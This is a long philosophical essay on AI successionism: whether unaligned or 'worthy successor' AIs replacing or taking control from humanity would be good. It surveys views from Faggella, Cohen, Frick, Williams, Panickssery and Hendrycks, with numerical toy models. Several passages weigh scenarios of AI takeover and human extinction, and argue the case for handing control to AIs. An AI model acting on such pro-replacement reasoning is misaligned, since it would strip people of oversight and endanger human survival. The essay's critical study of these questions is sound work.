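*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) considers what might follow if sentience is central to moral standing. The combined interests of insects could then outweigh human interests, and so could the interests of near-future AI systems, perhaps even those of a single system. Insects have no science or literature, so this conclusion about them cannot rest on their achievements.

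### AIs that nobody managed to align

The designers of Shiller's creatures want the creatures' lives to go well. AIs might instead replace us because their developers tried and failed to make them share human preferences. How bad that would be depends on what has value.

| What matters | Verdict on unaligned AIs replacing us |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Good or bad, depending on how much welfare the AIs would have |
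| People now alive | Very bad if they die, but a long delay to AI is bad for them too |
| The human species | Very bad however well the AIs live, and worth a long delay to prevent |
| Excellence | Good or bad, depending on what the AIs would discover and create |

The views in the second and third rows are easy to confuse, since human extinction is a disaster on both. Suppose that delaying AI by a century would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point but also delay a cure for ageing by a century. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, far fewer than the billions who would die waiting for the cure. Someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore oppose the delay, while someone who cares about the species may well accept it.

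Total utilitarians' usual reason for treating extinction as the worst possible outcome is that it would prevent a vast number of good lives. This reason doesn't automatically apply if AIs killed everyone, because they would probably build a civilisation afterwards, whereas there might be none after an asteroid strike.

Utilitarians might expect an AI civilisation to contain more welfare than a human one. An AI with strange goals could still be satisfied. It might delight in a paperclip as a collector delights in a wristwatch that looks pointless to everyone else. Developers also train AI systems largely on human writing, so even unaligned ones might have fairly familiar goals. And people are not utilitarians. They protect wild habitats that could house computers full of happy minds, breed animals to eat them, and spend most of their money on themselves and their families. A future under human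 control might therefore contain far less welfare than it could.

These considerations don't show that the two civilisations would be about equally good. A system can learn from human writing what people value without wanting any of it. Even if few people want to fill the universe with happy minds, a few with large resources might create a great many, and an AI civilisation might include nobody who wanted to. The argument also works only if the AIs are conscious, or if unconscious beings can have welfare.

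Contented paperclip makers also show that the welfare argument leaves out achievements. They might have excellent lives but never produce a proof or a poem, in which case the verdict in the fourth row is much worse than the one in the first.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel heard him speak at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, and describes the event in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the audience.

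In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked whether we should let AI take over if it could spread the flame much further and create bliss and forms of moral value that we can't imagine. He contrasted this "cosmic" question with questions that would tie our moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

A worthy successor must therefore be conscious and able to spread consciousness further than we can, and it should create new kinds of value. The bliss is part of the welfare argument. The new kinds of value might be impersonal, since he doesn't say they would be good for anyone, but they might also be new ways for a life to go well. He treats consciousness as perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, so he has no obvious reason to welcome the empty future.

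Faggella also uses his own word, "potentia", for what a successor should have. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to agree with this kind of view, says that for Faggella, morality requires us to create a species better than our own and then make way for it. Shapiro takes "potentia" to mean roughly "the spark of life". On this reading, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether one AI had more potentia than another, or more than we have.

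Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats Faggella's remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that creatures with opposable thumbs won't be the home of all moral value until the end of the universe. Most people could accept that, since it means only that other beings can matter, and perhaps that some could matter more than we do. To conclude that they should *replace* us, one must also assume that there isn't room for both. Shiller at least argues for this, on the grounds that humans use resources that AIs could use better. But a compromise like Bostrom's over hedonium would leave room for both, since AIs could have every galaxy except ours.

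Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an inherently important role in the universe. These beliefs are compatible, because something can be essential to a project and unnecessary once the project is finished, like the scaffolding for a cathedral. The objection would be stronger against someone who believed both that human lives matter for their own sake and that nothing would be lost when they ended.

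Other successionists appeal to evolution. Futurism reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution while arguing with Elon Musk at a party in 2015. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But a step can be natural without being desirable, just as creatures can be fitter without being better, as Moore argued.

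In Vox, Samuel replies that value is always value *to someone*, and that "we're valuable to us". This is close to Kraut's view that nothing is good without being good for someone or good of its kind. If Samuel is right, the part of Faggella's case that appeals to value from a cosmic vantage point fails. But Shiller's argument is unaffected, because the artificial creatures' lives would be valuable to *them*. Samuel can still make the separate claim that loyalty permits us to favour our own side.

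### Measures of value that fail at the maximum

Successionists who say that something other than welfare makes AIs worth more than us have to say what it is. One popular answer is complexity, since brains, societies and nearly everything else we care about are complex. Critics ask for a definition of complexity, and then ask which possible world would have the most of it.

The best-known definition of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A random string of a million zeros and ones is usually about as complex as a string of that length can be, since no program much shorter than the string will produce it. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 digits, so fewer than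 one string in a thousand has a program that short. A universe that maximised this kind of complexity would therefore be random noise.

Entropy is no better as a goal to maximize. In physics, it measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same on a large scale. If we ignore gravity, a box of particles has the most entropy when they have spread out into an even cloud of gas. Maximizing negative entropy, a measure of order, would instead produce a universe frozen at absolute zero. Intelligence may sound like a safer goal, but perhaps only because there is no agreed formula for it whose maximum we could inspect.

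Computer scientists have subtler measures, such as "logical depth", which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces a string takes to run. A string of ones has little depth, and so does noise, because a program that contains the noise can print it at once. Something that takes a long computation to produce has more depth, which sounds more like a civilisation. But a machine that spends a billion years on a pointless calculation can also produce a very deep string.

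The argument is sound against anyone who thinks that value simply *is* one of these quantities. If it were, more would always be better, and the universe with the most would be best. Nobody seems willing to say that about noise. (Hedonists, by contrast, have a consistent and sometimes sincere defence of hedonium.)

Complexity may still add value, just as salt improves soup even though a bowl of pure salt is inedible. It might make a world better only up to a point, or only in combination with order and someone to appreciate it, as in one of Moore's organic unities. The same problem arises outside successionism. An AI whose only goal was to keep as many humans alive as possible might store them unconscious in sealed containers, but that wouldn't show that human survival is worthless.

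Successionists can also reply that they don't want to maximise anything. A woman fifty years from now might have known an AI for most of her life. She finds it wiser and kinder than herself, loves its poetry, and would rather have it carry on after her than have children. She is judging its character as people do when they choose a friend or an heir, without a formula for value. If enough people chose as she did, AIs would succeed us without anybody pursuing an extreme.

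Her judgement could still be mistaken. A company can train an AI to be lovable, and the most lovable AI need not be the wisest or the kindest. Even if we expect people like her to judge well, we should be only as confident in their conclusion now as we are that they will reach it. If we were sure that good evidence would one day convince us, we should already be convinced. But if we think there is only a 30% chance of that, we should be about 30% confident, which is a poor basis for an irreversible decision that we could postpone.

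Some people sympathetic to Faggella reply differently. They say the process that shapes the future matters more than whether humans or AIs are in charge. They care whether that process is democratic or totalitarian, how widely it spreads power, and whether it continues to encourage curiosity and allow correction. They understand "potentia" as something like growth in complexity that respects individuals.

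This reply avoids favouring noise or frozen universes, because a process has no final state to maximise. But we still need to know what makes one process better than another. If it is better because of what it produces, we need an account of which products are good. If it is better because it gives everyone a say, then its value is largely a matter of people's interests and rights. Openness alone is not enough, since natural selection has produced new forms of life for billions of years and many of them are parasites. The reply also gives little support to replacement, because humans and AIs might take part in a good process together.

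### Which AIs would be good successors?

Critics distinguish *control* successionism, the view that humans should no longer steer the future, from *experiential* successionism, the view that a universe where only AIs have experiences could be as good as ours or better. Someone can accept either view without the other, since humans might live comfortably under AI rule, or might deliberately choose a future populated by AIs.

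Under one strict test, an unaligned AI is a good successor if handing it control is better than taking a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90 on average, so a future under a good successor must be worth more than 90.

People with an aligned AI could think for a century and then create the successor future instead of the human one, so the AIs of the successor future don't necessarily pass easily just because their welfare score is six times that of the human future. Suppose these people have an even chance of ending up with either future, and that an AI we built in a hurry would bring about the successor future with a probability of 30% and the empty future with a probability of 70%.

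| | Average W | Average E |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | 350 | 75 |
| Hand over to the hurried AI | 180 | 90 |

Someone who wants as much welfare as possible should keep control, even if she thinks AIs should eventually inherit the universe, while someone who cares only about excellence should hand it over at once. The case for handing over control depends on the empty future scoring 90. If the hurried AI filled that future with titanium cubes that scored 0, average excellence after a handover would fall to 27.

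The case for keeping control also depends on people being willing to use it well. If the chance that they would ever choose the successor future is below 16%, average welfare is higher with the hurried AI. The evidence that most people aren't utilitarians is relevant to that chance. But the 30% figure is just as uncertain. People who keep control can learn more about both figures, while people who have given it up may be unable to act on what they learn.

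Before trusting an AI with the future, we should look mainly at its preferences. Its own experience matters to how we should treat it, but its preferences affect the rest of the universe far more. If an AI wanted a great many of some object, and the objects happened to be conscious, they probably still wouldn't have very good lives, because nobody would be trying to make their lives good. A defender of unaligned AIs can answer that a civilisation of such AIs would need a huge number of workers, who might be conscious and enjoy the work. Whether this makes up for the AI's indifference depends on whether pleasure is an efficient way to motivate machines.

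Compassion may lead people to slide from the claim that we shouldn't mistreat a conscious AI to the claim that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. But even parents who would never want such a button don't let a small child run the government. AIs could just as fairly be compared to a soft-drinks company. People build companies too, and an automated one might spread through the galaxy maximising its profits, or something that once had to do with profits.

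The essay *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* claims that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the later, similar things it causes, whether or not they have DNA. A novel that inspires other novels has descendants in this sense. AIs are likewise inheriting almost everything in our culture that they can. The essay says that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, but this tendency doesn't show that we ought to indulge AIs. It also says that descendants are more worth indulging the less they harm other descendants, which counts against any AIs that would displace our children.

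A stranger proposal tries to identify a good successor without copying human values at all. Its supporters admit that it is wildly impractical.

1. Run a simulated Earth, restarting it when necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. Before the civilisation quite reaches our stage, find out whether its members would do for others what we are considering doing for them.
3. If they would, show them the real world and give them control of it.

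The people in the simulation would be AIs in the sense that they ran on computers, and they might think a thousand times faster than we do. The case for trusting them is a version of the golden rule. If every civilisation followed the policy, each would give up its own world and get another inside somebody else's simulation, and they might all prefer this to a 10% chance of extinction. The second step is meant to stop selfish civilisations from taking a new world without giving one up.

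The proposal would be hard to carry out. We would have to predict how the simulated people would treat a civilisation that *they* had simulated, and we couldn't run all of their computations in addition to our own. If they realised they were in a simulation, they might pretend to be kind. Rerunning evolution could also repeat an enormous amount of animal suffering. And if they turned out to be good successors, a similar history might have given them values similar to ours, in which case they would effectively be aligned with us. Still, the proposal supports handing over control for reasons of fairness, which don't depend on how happy or brilliant the successors are.

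### Handover and merger

People can give up control to AI without expecting humanity to die out. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting people in San Francisco who want humanity to survive but hope that a benevolent AI will direct its future. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests that we might ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit if we were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

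Teslo doubts that we could ever establish that an AI was that benevolent. She also asks when most of humanity would have consented, and what democracy would mean afterwards. A handover might be voluntary for those who made it but not for everyone else. Its supporters think the AI would look after us better than we look after ourselves, so they needn't think its life or works are worth more than ours. But people who have handed over control might be unable to object if the AI later decided that a future of AI successors was better. Someone who opposes replacement therefore also has a reason to oppose an unconditional handover.

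Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out a large group of people who want humanity to be replaced by transformed versions of *themselves*, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers, rather than by separate AIs. Torres thinks that most of Silicon Valley's dominant ideology favours some kind of replacement, and expects its followers to argue increasingly about which kind is best.

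One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote in 2017 that we could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or figure out what a successful merger with it would look like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. More recently he has said OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

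Torres is right that many arguments for replacement don't distinguish between AIs and uploaded, improved humans. If better lives are the reason to replace humans with AIs, they are equally a reason to replace them with improved uploads, and someone who admires vast intelligence needn't mind where it came from. The difference matters to people with a person-affecting view, because an upload might be the same person as before, and so someone now alive would benefit, while a newly built AI is certainly someone else.

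But Torres goes further and predicts that ordinary humans couldn't last long alongside such beings, who would find us useless and in the way. People who hope to live alongside posthumans may be naive, but they don't want humanity to die out, so it is misleading to describe them in the same terms as people who do.

Even plain statements can be hard to classify. In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers, including the AI industry critic Gary Marcus, took this to mean that machines should replace us. Marcus called it terrifying. In the post, Musk literally said only that starting something greater would count as a success for our species, and he didn't say what should happen to us afterwards.

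### Why the idea spreads

Nobody knows how many successionists there are. Samuel writes in Vox that the view is becoming highly influential. Teslo has overheard people defend it, but says it doesn't seem popular or common. Neither the guests at a symposium on worthy successors nor the people one meets in three weeks in San Francisco are a representative sample of AI researchers.

Some critics explain the view's appeal psychologically. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that our successors will be better than us lets them stop worrying and see themselves as heroes. The same belief may comfort people who are sad that machines will outdo them, or who want to be on the winning side. Another suggestion is that mathematicians and programmers spend so much time with elegant abstract structures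 that human life starts to look messy and second-rate.

Explaining a belief this way doesn't show that it is false, as people who offer such explanations generally admit. Someone could just as plausibly say that people believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy having a terrible secret. Shiller's argument would be no better or worse if everyone who accepted it did so for comfort.

If successionism spreads mainly because it relieves guilt, it should be more common among people who build powerful AI than among equally well-informed people who don't, which a survey could test. A developer who finds the view attractive could also ask herself whether she would still welcome humanity's replacement if it came from a technology she had no part in, such as another laboratory's genetically engineered animals.

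## Is there reason to keep humanity and wild nature apart from anyone's welfare?

Successionists sometimes appeal to impersonal value as a reason to replace humanity, but it can also be a reason to keep what we have. Critics of successionism illustrate this with a parable about a forest. A woman is enjoying a walk in the woods when a stranger offers her a much "forestier" forest, with plastic plants and drones. She says she likes real plants. When he asks why, she mentions their variety, their smell, the insects that live in them and the rustle of leaves in the wind. He replies that nanotechnology could give her more of all of these, and that her attachment to real forests is therefore mere backwardness.

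The stranger assumes that her list is complete and that anything with more of the listed features is better. But she may have left out something she can't put into words. Even if the list is complete, she may want to keep *this* forest.

One reply to the parable is that plastic is a silly idea of an improvement. A better forest would have trees the size of coastal redwoods, with plants and worms living in soil high in the branches, natural handholds for climbing, and no ticks or mosquitoes. Many people would be delighted to have such a forest somewhere. Besides, most American forests are already replacements. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwoods, and a foreign fungus has almost wiped out the American chestnut. People who make this reply needn't want the new forest everywhere, since they can value variety too.

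The reply shows that one bad imitation is no reason to reject every improvement. It doesn't settle whether we have any reason to keep an ordinary forest if the new one really would be better.

### Cohen on keeping valuable things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thinks there is. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Cohen was a Marxist, and his conservatism is about valuable things in general, not right-wing politics.

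Cohen says that we can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for the value it contains. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly finer statue, but only by destroying a fine one. Someone who cares only about how much beauty there is should welcome the exchange. Cohen thinks that anyone who made the exchange happily would wrongly treat the first statue as only a container for beauty. He also recognises a more personal attachment, as when someone keeps a cheap watch because it was her father's. But even people with no special connection to the statue should protect it.

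The scores for the four futures leave out this reason for keeping things. Moving from the human future to the successor one raises excellence from 60 to 90, but on Cohen's view we also have a reason not to lose the particular things that made up the 60.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2022) agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but doubts that this is enough to support Cohen's bias. Suppose you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses in acquiring another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Nebel doesn't think it obvious that you have anything special to regret. We also see no reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one is available.

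Another of his objections matters more for AI. If All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, became a Christian rock record label and we could reverse the change straight afterwards, Cohen would surely want to. But Cohen's principle protects whatever valuable things exist now, so if the label has any value, the principle gives us reason to keep it and none to restore the college. Similarly, if AIs replaced humanity, the principle would then protect the AIs.

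Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and its preservation is good *for it*. He also accepts the common view that coming into existence can't be better for something than never existing. So we can benefit an existing forest by leaving it alone, but we can't benefit a new forest by planting it in the old one's place.

This explains the bias only for people who accept that things can be good or bad for a forest. Nebel is inclined to accept this, since bulldozing an ecosystem seems bad for it in much the same way as dumping radioactive waste there. Someone who thinks that things can be good or bad only for sentient beings could use his principle to protect people but not trees.

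### Does humanity's survival matter in itself?

Humanity may itself be worth keeping. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, but others will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because it allows many more good lives, while others think humanity itself is worth conserving.

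Johann Frick takes the second view in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, much as a great work of art or a natural wonder does, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. On his view, we can want humanity to survive without wanting as many people as possible, just as someone can want a language to survive without wanting as many speakers as possible. If we should instead prevent extinction because happy lives are good, we seem to have the same kind of reason to increase the population whenever we can. Many people reject that, since they think we have reason to make people happy but not to create more people who would be happy.

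Frick's argument counts against replacement only if AIs wouldn't be a continuation of humanity. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* discusses a case from the end of Frick's paper, in which people go on existing but each generation starts from scratch, unaware of any before it. Frick says that the species survives but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If so, AIs who carried on our languages, sciences and arts might preserve more of humanity than those people would. Frick's view therefore opposes replacement only if the biological species, or at least our human way of living, is part of what has final value.

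The same difficulty affects other explanations. In a paper announced by Queen's University, Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why human extinction is bad. He sees a problem for utilitarians, since a dystopia with more people might contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one less so. But if rational activity is what makes our survival valuable, AIs might supply plenty of it.

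Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, doubts that it matters from an impersonal point of view when our species ends. Our species will end eventually whatever we do, and it isn't clear why a history of two million years should be better than a history of one million. He thinks we have more ordinary reasons to care. People want successors who will think about them and their work, and this wish is a decent part of a human life, like the wish for children. Other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the successors would suffer badly.

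Frick and Lenman disagree less than they seem to. We can think that humanity has final value without thinking that it would be better if it lasted longer, just as we can value a symphony without wishing it were longer. But the fact that a painting will eventually fade is no reason to destroy it, and the certainty of extinction likewise doesn't show that we have no reason to keep humanity going now. AIs might satisfy a novelist's wish for readers in the next century, but probably not a couple's wish for grandchildren.

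We may also owe it to the dead to continue. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that causing our own extinction would wrong earlier people who made sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Most of these people had human descendants in mind, but someone who died fighting for democracy might have been glad to see AIs carry it on. The argument is therefore weaker against some kinds of replacement by AIs than against a future with nobody in it.

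Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, rejects several of these reasons. She applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. She concludes that extinction could be wrong because existing people would suffer, die or be traumatised, but not because rational life and civilisation would be lost. Frick can accept this as an account of what we owe one another, since an event can be bad without wronging anyone. But then he can't say that a generation that peacefully let humanity die out would wrong people by losing its civilisation.

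### The last man and other planets

The best-known example of destroying nature that nobody will miss comes from the philosopher Richard Routley's "Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?" (1973). The last man on Earth sets about destroying every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. A familiar liberal principle holds that people may do as they like if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man doesn't violate this principle, but Routley thinks he acts wrongly, and concludes that the principle leaves out something important about nature.

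In another version, the last people know that radiation has made them infertile. They kill off the wild animals and turn the remaining forests into plantations and quarries, perhaps just to keep themselves busy. This version removes the suspicion that we object only to one man's spite.

Animals can have welfare, and even a painless death takes away the rest of an animal's life, so a clearer test of impersonal value would have the last man fell the last redwoods or blow up a canyon. This is close to Moore's case of the two worlds, but it adds someone who destroys things deliberately, and our disapproval of him can get mixed up with our judgement about what he destroys. We can separate the two by supposing that lightning burns down the same redwoods after everyone is dead. We probably think the trees are valuable if the fire seems almost as bad, and were probably judging the man if it hardly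 seems to matter.

Robert Sparrow makes the agent's character the main issue in "The Ethics of Terraforming" (1999). Terraforming means altering a whole planet so that humans can live there. Sparrow argues that it would show aesthetic insensitivity and hubris, and he calls it arrogant vandalism. Someone who looks at the deserts and canyons of Mars and sees only a building site fails to respond to their beauty, and someone who thinks it is our place to remake whole worlds overestimates our powers.

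This argument has the advantage of not having to show that Mars would be worth anything in a universe without observers, because the terraformers are observers and they ignore the beauty in front of them. But it also makes the objection depend on their attitude. Engineers who flatten a hill to build a hospital aren't usually arrogant, and they may be sorry to lose the view.

Converting planets into computers would be more destructive than terraforming, since it might leave no mountains. Sparrow's two criticisms apply at least as strongly to people who would convert every planet they could reach without looking at any first. They apply less clearly to a civilisation that needed homes for billions of conscious minds, surveyed the planets carefully, and left the most beautiful ones intact. If unconscious machines did the converting, it would be odd to accuse them of hubris, but we could still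 accuse the people who set them going.

Another problem is that the planets are far away. Nebel discusses Samuel Scheffler's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value, and that we can value only things we are acquainted with. Nobody is acquainted with a planet in another galaxy, so on this view we have no such reason to preserve it. Nebel thinks we do have reason to preserve remote planets, even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones. People who don't share that intuition may see little wrong with converting them.

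### Taking our own side

Other people oppose replacement for partial reasons, like a parent's reasons to care for her own child. They do not claim that humanity is impersonally valuable.

Bernard Williams's "The Human Prejudice" (2006) is the classic defence of giving special weight to human beings. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which we are or aren't important, so this special weight doesn't rest on a mistake about our cosmic importance. He also denies that favouring humans is like racism. We treat the fact that someone is a human being as a reason to help them, whereas racists seldom treat race as a sufficient reason and usually claim that it goes with stupidity or some other fault.

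Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who are well informed about us and conclude that this part of the universe will never be better until they remove us. He thinks the only question left at that stage is which side you are on, and that a person who agreed to help the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would have missed the point.

His example is most convincing when somebody is about to get rid of us. If people slowly had fewer children and left the world to AIs they liked, it would be harder to say which side a loyal human should be on, because loyalty doesn't usually require people to have children.

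Nina Panickssery makes a more personal version of the argument in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but she opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

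But she would accept very gradual change if each generation produced and endorsed the next, as in our evolution from chimps. She contrasts this with a case in which chimps farm llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. She might even accept a much faster version of gradual change, in which her family lived as uploads and their distant descendants came out of the simulation, as long as every life along the way was fully real. So she cares more about preserving a line of descent than a particular kind of body.

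One reader objects that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. A preference isn't a good guide to action just because it's innate. But most people who think carefully about their love for their family still endorse it, while few would endorse a taste for revenge after the same thought. Panickssery also admits that it would be strange to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. By the same reasoning, she can't expect the AIs of the successor future to prefer humans.

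The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the strongest reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones like these, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He also expects impartial reasons to favour extinction eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, puts partiality into a formula. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposes that an agent *u* should value an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare, weighted by how closely each individual is connected to the agent:

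S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the welfare of individual *i*, and c(i) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how connected they are to *u*. An egoist gives herself a 1 and everyone else a 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone a 1. Hendrycks thinks the right weights are in between, so that a parent cares most about her own child but still cares a little about strangers.

To measure connectedness, he treats an agent's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, skills and values. In a simple version of the calculation, we take each piece that another individual shares, divide its size by the number of individuals who carry it, add up the results, and divide the total by the size of the whole identity. Suppose your identity contains 100 units of information. Ten people, including you and your spouse, share 40 units of language and general knowledge. Another 5 units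 are memories that only you and your spouse have. Your spouse's connectedness to you is (40/10 + 5/2)/100, or 0.065. A stranger who shares only the 40 units of language and general knowledge gets 0.04. The memories count for more per unit because fewer people carry them.

The same formula can apply to a community, with its laws, history and relationships as the identity. Suppose a million people each have a welfare of 10 and together carry all of their community's identity. Their weights add up to 1, so S is 10. Then add 99 million AIs, each with a welfare of 1, who share only general knowledge amounting to a tenth of that identity. Total welfare rises from 10 million to 109 million. But the AIs are now 99% of the population, so they get 99% of the credit for the general knowledge, which moves weight from people with a welfare of 10 to AIs with a welfare of 1. S changes by 0.1 × 0.99 × (1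 − 10), to about 9.1. Adding more AIs lowers S slightly further.

This is why Hendrycks's view counts against rapid replacement. Interchangeable AIs that arrive all at once have little connection with the people already here. AIs that take on particular roles and build long relationships acquire memories that hardly anyone else has, so their welfare comes to count for more. Hendrycks therefore wants society to restrict AIs' autonomy until it has assimilated them.

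Under Eigenism, nothing has impersonal value, since only welfare counts, however the formula weights it. But the formula penalises uniformity. A billion identical minds share the credit one would have had alone. Giving each a different serial number wouldn't increase that credit, because the numbers aren't part of the community's identity.

The formula has the same problem with suffering as the halving rule for identical copies. If the 99 million newcomers were in agony, with a welfare of −50 each, S would be about 4.06, still positive. With a trillion of them, S would be about 4. Hendrycks suggests a variant that gives more weight to the worst off, but there too the number of victims would hardly matter once it was large enough.

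### When the replacement is much better

Most of these views give some reason to keep what exists, but they differ about what should happen if the replacement would be much better.

| View | What it protects | Does it forbid a much better replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Particular valuable things | No, because the bias has limits |
| Frick | Humanity, as something with final value | Only if that value always outweighs welfare |
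| Lenman | People's wish for successors | No, because the wish can give way |
| Routley | Living things nobody will miss | His example doesn't say, since the last man creates nothing better |
| Sparrow | Modesty and a sense of beauty | Only if the replacement shows arrogance or insensitivity |
| Williams | Our own side | Yes, if others force it on us |
| Panickssery | Her own kind and its descendants | Yes, unless it is gradual and each generation endorses it |
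| Hendrycks | The welfare of those connected to us | No, if welfare rises enough |

Cohen calls conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things. He doesn't say how much value they should give up. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes his warning that readers shouldn't expect him to weigh this truth against others. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing his paper, the bias isn't absolute. As a rough model, suppose we count everything in the human future at 1.5 times its value because it belongs to a civilisation that already exists. Its excellence of 60 would then count as 90, which ties with the successor future. But its welfare of 100 would count as only 150, against the successor future's 600. To match that, we would have to count the human future at six times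 its value, which is far more than the example of the two statues supports.

Frick's view faces a similar problem. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that anyone who counts a further value alongside the welfare of future lives will face conflicts between the two, and can't plausibly resolve them. If humanity's final value always came first, we would have to keep our species going even when all its members were miserable. If it doesn't, a large enough gain in welfare will outweigh it. Fanciullo prefers to explain the badness of extinction by the welfare of future lives alone. That avoids the conflict, but it also removes any objection to replacing us with AIs who would live better lives, so people who find replacement disturbing have little reason to accept his view.

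Hendrycks's formula sets an exact threshold for when replacing people with AIs counts as an improvement. If AIs replace all of the million people and preserve only the general knowledge, which is a tenth of the community's identity, S is 0.1 times the AIs' average welfare, however many AIs there are. Replacement is then an improvement if their average welfare is more than 100, ten times ours. If the AIs have instead lived among us for generations and carry 60% of our identity, they need an average of only about 17. The shared history that is supposed to give AIs a reason to protect us therefore also makes it easier to justify replacing us.

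Hendrycks mentions a variant that could block this. It uses the logarithm of welfare for irreplaceable people and treats their destruction as zero welfare, so losing even one of them is infinitely bad. But people die in every realistic future, and the variant has trouble ranking futures that are all infinitely bad.

Williams and Panickssery don't rely on humanity being better than whatever would replace it, so they can refuse even a much better replacement. But their position gives no reason to refuse to anyone who isn't on humanity's side, including the AIs. It also gives a reason to protect forests or distant planets only so far as people care about them.

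But even a weak bias like Cohen's might justify keeping the Earth and its forests if AIs had the other galaxies, as in Bostrom's compromise over hedonium.

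## How much may people be asked to give up for beauty or excellence?

If AIs had every other galaxy, they would give up very little by leaving the Earth and its forests alone. Other choices would require giving up far more. Someone who prefers the successor future to the uniform one for its excellence gives up 400 points of welfare to gain 89 points of excellence. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the two kinds of value combine.

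### Four ways to combine welfare and excellence

The most cautious option is to use excellence only as a tie-breaker between futures with equal welfare, so that nobody has to give up welfare for beauty. But no two of the four futures have equal welfare, so this rule ranks them exactly as total welfare does. Real futures would hardly ever tie either.

We might loosen the rule by treating small differences in welfare as ties, but then its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose a gap of 5 points or less counts as a tie. Future A has 100 points of welfare and no excellence, B has 96 and 50, and C has 92 and 100. B beats A because their welfare roughly ties and B has more excellence, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a gap of 8 points is too large to count as a tie. Whichever future we choose, the rule ranks another one above it.

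A simple alternative is to add the two scores together:

V = W + kE

Here V is the overall value of a future, and k is how many points of welfare one point of excellence is worth. A classical utilitarian sets k to 0.

| k | Human | Successor | Uniform | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 280 | 870 | 1,003 | 270 |
| 4 | 340 | 960 | 1,004 | 360 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,050 | 1,005 | 450 |
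| 12 | 820 | 1,680 | 1,012 | 1,080 |

The successor future beats the uniform one when 600 + 90k is more than 1,000 + k, which means k must be above 400/89, or about 4.5. The empty future beats the human one when 90k is more than 100 + 60k, which means k must be above 100/30, or about 3.3. Anyone who gives excellence enough weight to prefer the successor future to the uniform one must therefore also prefer a world of unfeeling machines to a world of people. When k is above about 11.2, the empty future also beats the uniform one, despite the uniform future's vast number of contented minds.

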